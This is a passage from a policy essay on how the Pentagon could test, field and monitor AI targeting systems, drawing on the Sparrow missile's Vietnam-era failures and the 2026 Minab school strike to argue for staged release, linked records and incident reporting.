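GAO has also found that the Pentagon's testing policies don't fully reflect leading practices for getting products out quickly. It wants testers involved early enough to help shape a design. Involving them early would save more time than skipping the final trial.

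### Whether untested is better than late

Hegseth argues for taking more risk in buying weapons so that troops face less risk in combat. His argument is persuasive when several conditions all hold, but each is doubtful for AI targeting.

To justify fielding, a new system, even with its faults, has to be better than what the troops already have. The Predator was, but the Mark 14 torpedo arguably wasn't, since older American submarines were still firing the Mark 10, which had a simpler exploder that usually worked. A targeting system should be compared with analysts doing the same job by hand, but the public evidence covers little except speed. Speed matters a great deal when the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but very little when it is a building.

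Someone has to notice the faults in use. This seems to me the crux — or rather, it is where the two sides' examples differ most, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let *p* be the chance that the system is harmful, *L* the harm it does in a month if so, and *d* the months before anyone notices. Let *v* be its monthly benefit if it is good, and *t* the months that a test takes. If the test would catch the fault, testing first is better when

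*p* × *L* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *v* × *t*

In an invented example, a test takes two months, a good system brings a benefit of 10 units a month, and a bad one does 30 units of harm a month. If users would notice the fault within a week, or a quarter of a month, testing before fielding is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad system is above 73 per cent. If they would take six months, it is worthwhile above 10 per cent.

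Users find out immediately when a drone won't take off, and submarine crews knew quickly that something was wrong with the Mark 14 torpedo. But if a program leaves real targets off its list, or labels a clinic as a command post, its users may never find out. The argument for fielding quickly is therefore strongest for equipment that fails visibly, and weaker for targeting software, whose failures are often hard to see.

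The maker has to be able to fix the fault quickly. AI does well here, and this is the best argument for fielding it quickly. Contractors retrained Maven's algorithms overnight for Ukraine, while the M16 rifle didn't get its chrome chamber for years. But a repair can't start until someone reports the fault.

The people who take the risk of early fielding should also be the ones who gain from it. Troops who get a truck early accept its faults in return for protection. With a targeting system, much of the risk of error falls on civilians near the target, who gain nothing when the software is fielded two months sooner. Hegseth's trade between two kinds of risk leaves out the risk to these civilians.

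Some AI tools probably don't need to wait. If a model drafts supply requests and a clerk checks them, *L* is small and *d* is short, so the headquarters should probably start using it.

### Staged release, rollback and limits on use

Software companies usually give a new version to a few users, watch what happens, and return to the old version if it goes wrong, rather than hold one big trial before release. The armed forces could do the same, which would answer much of the complaint that testing delays fielding.

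In a **staged release**, one targeting cell might get the new model while nine others keep the old one. Suppose each cell handles 100 recommendations a day and the old model is wrong on 1 per cent of them. If the new model is wrong on 2 per cent, testers need about 800 scored recommendations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. One cell produces that many in eight days, during which the other nine are not exposed to the new fault.

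A fielding stage is only a slow launch unless someone scores it by establishing whether each recommendation was right. The cell that goes first also has to face conditions like those the others will face. A staff in Korea would learn very little from eight good days in a quiet desert headquarters. An independent tester should choose the cell and the scoring rule, or the programme office will be tempted to pick the customer most favourable to the system.

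The AI testing manual already tells testers to support **rollback** to the earlier version. Rollback limits the harm from a fault only once someone notices it, so in the formula it reduces the harm after *d* but doesn't shorten *d*, and it can't undo the damage from a bomb already dropped.

Rollback also requires a workable fallback. A cell that replaced its model last week can restore the old one if the vendor still allows it. A headquarters that has just adopted its first AI targeting system would have to return to doing the work by hand, without the much larger staff that manual targeting once required. Because the first release is the hardest to undo, it deserves a harder test than any later one.

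**Limits on use** come closest to what the Predator needed. The tester lists what a system may do, instead of passing or failing it as a whole. It might be allowed to find vehicles in open desert by day but not in towns, or to summarise reports but not rank targets. The tester adds to the list as evidence comes in, so commanders can use the system early for the tasks it has been tested on.

Written limits on a system's use are weak, as the vague warning Patriot crews received about long running times showed. Software can enforce some limits, for instance by not displaying detections from regions where it has not been tested. For others, such as limits on what staff ask a language model to do, testers can only check the logs afterwards.

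Used together, these measures would be better than a single gate for most AI that the Pentagon buys, and better than the production rule for all of it. A gate is still needed before a headquarters first uses a system's recommendations to choose what to strike. At that point, staged release has no scored record yet, the old method may be about to disappear, and errors tend to stay hidden. Judging by the mine-resistant vehicles, the gate could be small. Within weeks, testers would answer the one question that can't wait, which for a targeting system is how often the staff using it would strike something they shouldn't.

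Congress could add a rule about use to section 4171's existing rule about production. The section already mentions operational use, but only to require a report afterward. Commanders would still need an exception for emergencies, which the law could allow if the commander signs for the decision and the Director is told the same day.

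## Learning from combat after fielding

Even a good test will miss some faults, because combat involves enemies, workloads and rough handling that no trial fully reproduces. The last of the eight practices is to find those faults quickly and trace them to their causes. The US Navy did this in 1968, when it investigated why its air-to-air missiles kept missing over North Vietnam.

### A missile for shooting down bombers

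The F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter of the Vietnam War, at first had no gun and relied on two kinds of missile. The Sidewinder steered towards the heat of an engine. The longer-range Sparrow steered towards the fighter's own radar waves reflecting off the target. According to *Freedoms Flying Snake*, a Marine Corps University article, the Navy wanted a missile that could hit a large, straight-flying bomber from as far away as possible.

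The Sparrow missile destroyed its target 80 to 90 per cent of the time in development tests, and operational tests predicted a hit rate of 71 per cent. Between 1965 and 1968, American crews fired about 330 Sparrows over North Vietnam and shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8 per cent. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) explains that nearly all the test targets were drones that flew high and straight, and many had artificially strong radar reflections. Testers also stored and handled the missiles with care. When a missile failed anyway, they blamed bad maintenance or a badly run test, and so dismissed the failures that best predicted performance in service.

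Over North Vietnam, the Sparrow's targets were small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. Its long range was little use because the equipment for telling friend from enemy was unreliable, so crews in effect had to see an aircraft before firing at it. *Raytheon AAM-N-2,3,6/AIM-101/AIM-7/RIM-7 Sparrow*, a reference page on the missile's versions, adds that the missile could not hit anything closer than about 1,500 metres, so a pilot who had seen the enemy might already be too near to shoot.

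### The Ault review

In 1968 the head of the Navy, Admiral Thomas Moorer, ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why Navy pilots were shooting down so few enemy fighters and how to triple their success. Earlier inquiries had each looked at one part of the problem, such as training or the combat record of particular carriers, and had kept making the same recommendations. Ault's team instead studied the missiles at every stage, from manufacture through combat use to repair. It visited factories, depots, carriers and air stations, and held a conference at which more than 200 people identified about 200 problems. The findings appeared in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969).

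The team's most useful product was an estimate of how often each step of a Sparrow shot worked:

| Step | Tests of new missiles | Fleet practice firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system works | 87% | 57% | Not known separately |
| Missile works | 82% | 65% | Not known separately |
| Both of these work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile launches without a misfire | 98% | 87% | 75% |
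| Crew makes no error | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuse works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The last four steps in each column multiply to give the total. Success fell by 44 percentage points from the tests of new missiles to combat, and 34 of those points were lost before any missile was fired at an enemy. Ordinary squadrons firing at practice targets could therefore have exposed most of the problem without a war. The largest further loss in combat came from crew errors, as crews made no error in 96 per cent of practice shots but only 68 per cent of combat shots.

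Ault's team found causes for each of these losses. The Navy had designed the Sparrow to launch from a rail, but the Phantom ejected it, and this change caused most of the misfires. The Phantom's computer calculated firing ranges for a high-flying bomber, so in a low dogfight crews judged the range by eye. In mock fights over an instrumented range, experienced pilots took about half their simulated shots when the missile could not have hit. A crew also needed about 5.2 seconds to launch, and a fighter flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.3 kilometres in that time.

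On the carriers, sailors repeatedly loaded and unloaded the same missiles, which damaged fins and connectors. The loading crews also handled bombs, and the team remarked that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs". A faulty guidance unit took about nine months to return from repair. Some squadrons had gone to war with aircraft that had never fired a missile.

The Navy had nine separate reports for missile malfunctions, and many had led to little or no action, much as the Bureau of Ordnance had at first dismissed submarine crews' complaints about the Mark 14 torpedo. The team recommended a single reporting system and instruments in every practice missile to radio back what went wrong. It also recommended that each fighter fire at least one missile a year, that repair shops have stricter inspections, and that experienced pilots run a school for fighter crews. It estimated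 that its proposals would cost about $62 million at first and $20 million a year after that, and warned that they would not turn the Sparrow into a true dogfight missile.

### How much each change helped

The school, which became known as Topgun, opened in late 1968 and had trained more than 200 naval aviators by mid-1972. Students practised against aircraft that resembled the enemy's in size and performance, and instructors urged them to use the Sidewinder instead of the Sparrow. Between January 1972 and January 1973, Navy Phantoms shot down 24 aircraft and lost two to enemy fighters, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force, which had concentrated on better equipment, shot down 48 and lost 24, a ratio of 2 to 1. Angevine considers training the key difference, as did the Air Force crews whom researchers interviewed after the war.

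The Sparrow itself hardly improved during the Vietnam War. CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* gives its success rate as 8 per cent early in the war, 11 per cent in 1972 and 1973, and 51 per cent for a newer version in the 1991 Gulf War. Duddy (2025), in *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam*, also concludes that wartime changes to the missiles did little to improve results. The Navy scored 23 of its 24 victories of 1972–73 with the Sidewinder, so part of its success came from avoiding the Sparrow, on which Ault's team had spent most of its effort.

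William Sayers, a former military analyst, argues in HistoryNet that the school gets too much credit. Navy pilots attacked from the sea, where ships' radar could warn them of approaching fighters. Air Force crews mostly flew in over land from Thailand with poor radar cover, and the enemy often came up behind them unseen. By his figures, the crews of 81 per cent of American aircraft lost in air combat did not know they were under attack, or realised too late. After the Air Force opened a warning centre called Teaball in August 1972, its fighters on patrol against enemy aircraft shot down 15 and lost one.

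Sayers also objects that the Navy fought too few battles for its ratio to mean much. He has a point, since one more loss would have cut it from 12 to 8, but a second loss would also have halved his own figure for Teaball. The best evidence for the school is the Navy's earlier record. Its ships had improved radar from early 1967, yet in the 13 months to October 1968 its pilots shot down only nine fighters for six losses. Better warning was therefore not enough for the Navy, although it probably mattered more for the Air Force. The enemy changed tactics and the Navy improved its Sidewinders in the same years, so nobody can tell exactly how much each change helped.

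### What a review of military AI would need

A similar breakdown would be useful for an AI targeting system. A strike goes right only if the intelligence is correct and current, the software makes a sound recommendation, the operator catches any error, and the weapon hits what the operator chose. To estimate how often each step works, a headquarters has to save four records for every recommendation and link them:

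- **What the system showed.** This includes the picture, the label, the confidence score, the rank, any warning, and the date of each piece of intelligence behind them. For a language model, it also includes the question and the full answer.
- **Which version ran,** with its instructions, thresholds and data feeds.
- **What the operator did,** in the same detail as a test log, along with which warnings they dismissed and who approved the strike.
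- **What the weapon struck,** and what investigators later found had been there.

Without the first two records, investigators of an AI error could not tell which part had failed, just as Ault's team could not tell whether a missile or a radar had failed in combat. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong place. A headquarters that knew only the total might retrain its model. With the linked records, it might find that 14 errors came from old entries in a database, four from the model and two from operators who overruled good advice, in which case it should update the database first.

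### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". That is about 340 a day over the 38-day campaign.

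These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, counts 13,500 American strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software nominated the target, or only that the staff planned the strike on its map. Stanley also said that the software had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", but in the same statement he said that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. The figure in seconds presumably covers only one step of targeting.

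None of these sources gives figures for how many recommendations staff rejected or how many strikes hit the wrong target. Even 99 per cent accuracy would leave 130 mistaken strikes in 13,000.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in total. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), put the number of children killed at 123 or more. President Trump blamed Iran, but The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two American officials who said the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible.

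Officials have also told reporters that the target information was out of date, and public evidence supports them. The school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing analysis by the Washington Post, reported that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area there from 2017. The New Arab (2026) reported that, according to three sources quoted by CNN, the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and the military ignored them for "expediency".

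Nobody has established publicly what part AI played in the Minab school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that the causes included over-reliance on AI, old imagery and staffing cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not evidence from the inquiry.

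Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

Most of these accounts could be true together. If an old database listed the building as part of a naval base, software could have recommended it as a target without any technical fault, and an officer could have approved it without looking at a new picture. Palantir's statement and the complaint about over-reliance would then both be correct. But analysts might instead have put the building on a target list years earlier, without AI. The two possibilities need different fixes, and linked records would show which one happened.

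Whatever role the software played, testers could have planted outdated entries among real ones before the war and watched whether staff working at the pace of the war's first day checked them.

The official inquiry is complete or nearly so, but the public has not seen it. The military began an independent investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the report has been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further investigation. In mid-October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been almost finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until at least after the 3 November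 elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The military may have corrected its procedures in private, but other users of the same software cannot learn from the findings until they can read them.

### Fast feedback in Ukraine

Drone makers in Ukraine hear about failures much sooner. A pilot watching through the drone's camera can see the drone miss and tell the maker that day. Stanley praised this ability to find problems on the battlefield and deploy solutions "at the speed of warfare". Ukraine's government also gives drone units points for strikes they confirm on video, and units can spend these points on more drones. This lets makers and officials find out which models work. Jamming makes such speed necessary, since a drone that works in spring may fail by summer.

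The same feedback has made some manufacturers wary of AI. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets because they are all camouflaged. The manufacturers who spoke to the newspaper also thought the risk to civilians was too high.

Some feedback also moves quickly at American headquarters. Maven's engineers work alongside its users, and Stanley said his teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. But users ask for what they notice is missing, such as a data feed, and they rarely notice that a building on the list has the wrong label. The Ukrainian method can also miss this kind of error, because a unit earns nothing for sending in a video of a strike on the wrong vehicle.

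### Monitoring for drift

Distribution shift can also build up gradually while a system is in use, which engineers call drift. The simplest check compares incoming data with the test data. Suppose 60 per cent of the test images showed desert, 30 per cent towns and 10 per cent mountains, but this week's images are 30 per cent desert, 60 per cent towns and 10 per cent mountains. One common measure, the population stability index, takes each category and multiplies the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds the results:

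(0.3 − 0.6) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.3) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) + 0 = 0.42

Analysts often treat an index above 0.25 as a large change. A high value is only a reason to rerun the tests on images of towns, because the index doesn't measure accuracy. The staff can also track how many objects the software flags each day and how often operators overrule it.

To measure accuracy, independent reviewers have to score a random sample of recommendations. If 2 per cent are wrong and reviewers check ten a day, there is a 24 per cent chance that they will find no errors in the first week. If they check 50 a day, the chance of finding none in the first two days is 13 per cent. But in a campaign that opens with 1,000 targets in a day, about 20 would be wrong on the first day, which is another reason to test before the first strike.

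As officials describe it, the Minab error would not have set off a drift alarm, because the data about the building had stayed the same while the building changed. Software can catch this by tracking the age of each piece of intelligence, as the Pentagon's platform reportedly did, but staff in a hurry can dismiss a warning. It would be safer to keep a target off the strike list until a named person has checked a recent picture, with the same signed exception for emergencies as for untested software.

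### Incident reports and their limits

Ault's proposal to merge nine reporting systems into one would suit AI as well. Operators should be able to report a bad recommendation, even one caught in time, from the screen where it appears, and the system should attach the linked records automatically. Near misses matter because they come from the same faults as disasters and are much more common. Someone outside the programme office should read the reports and reply to the people who sent them, or those people will stop reporting.

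Hudson goes further and wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Stopping all use of Maven during a war would put troops at risk, since nearly every strike depended on it in some way. Ault's review, for comparison, did not ground the Phantom. A narrower pause would be easier to defend. After Minab, for instance, commanders could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose records were older than a certain date, while continuing to attack launchers that crews could see.

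The armed forces can learn from combat even when secrecy limits what outsiders can check. The order for Ault's review was confidential, but the three main contractors took part and the Navy acted on the results. In the Minab case, the head of a company whose model ran inside the system said he did not know whether anyone had used it. A maker without that information can't repair a fault or rule one out.

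A pilot whose missile missed could report it when he landed, but the people who suffer most from a targeting error, such as the families in Minab, usually have no way to do so. Investigators learned of the school because so many children died there and because reporters could get satellite pictures. If a missile destroys the wrong house and kills two people, probably nobody outside the town will hear of it. A record of known incidents will therefore omit many smaller ones and make the software look safer than it is. The staffing cuts that officials blamed for the Minab error also make it harder to collect civilians' accounts. Erfan mentions deep cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection office.

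Some errors also enter the record as successes, just as torpedoes that exploded early looked like hits through a periscope. If a missile destroys the building its crew aimed at, the damage report will count the target as destroyed even if the building was a clinic. Reviewers can find such cases only by examining a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaints. As in a test, they should use new evidence, such as local accounts, and should not know how the building was labeled on the target list.
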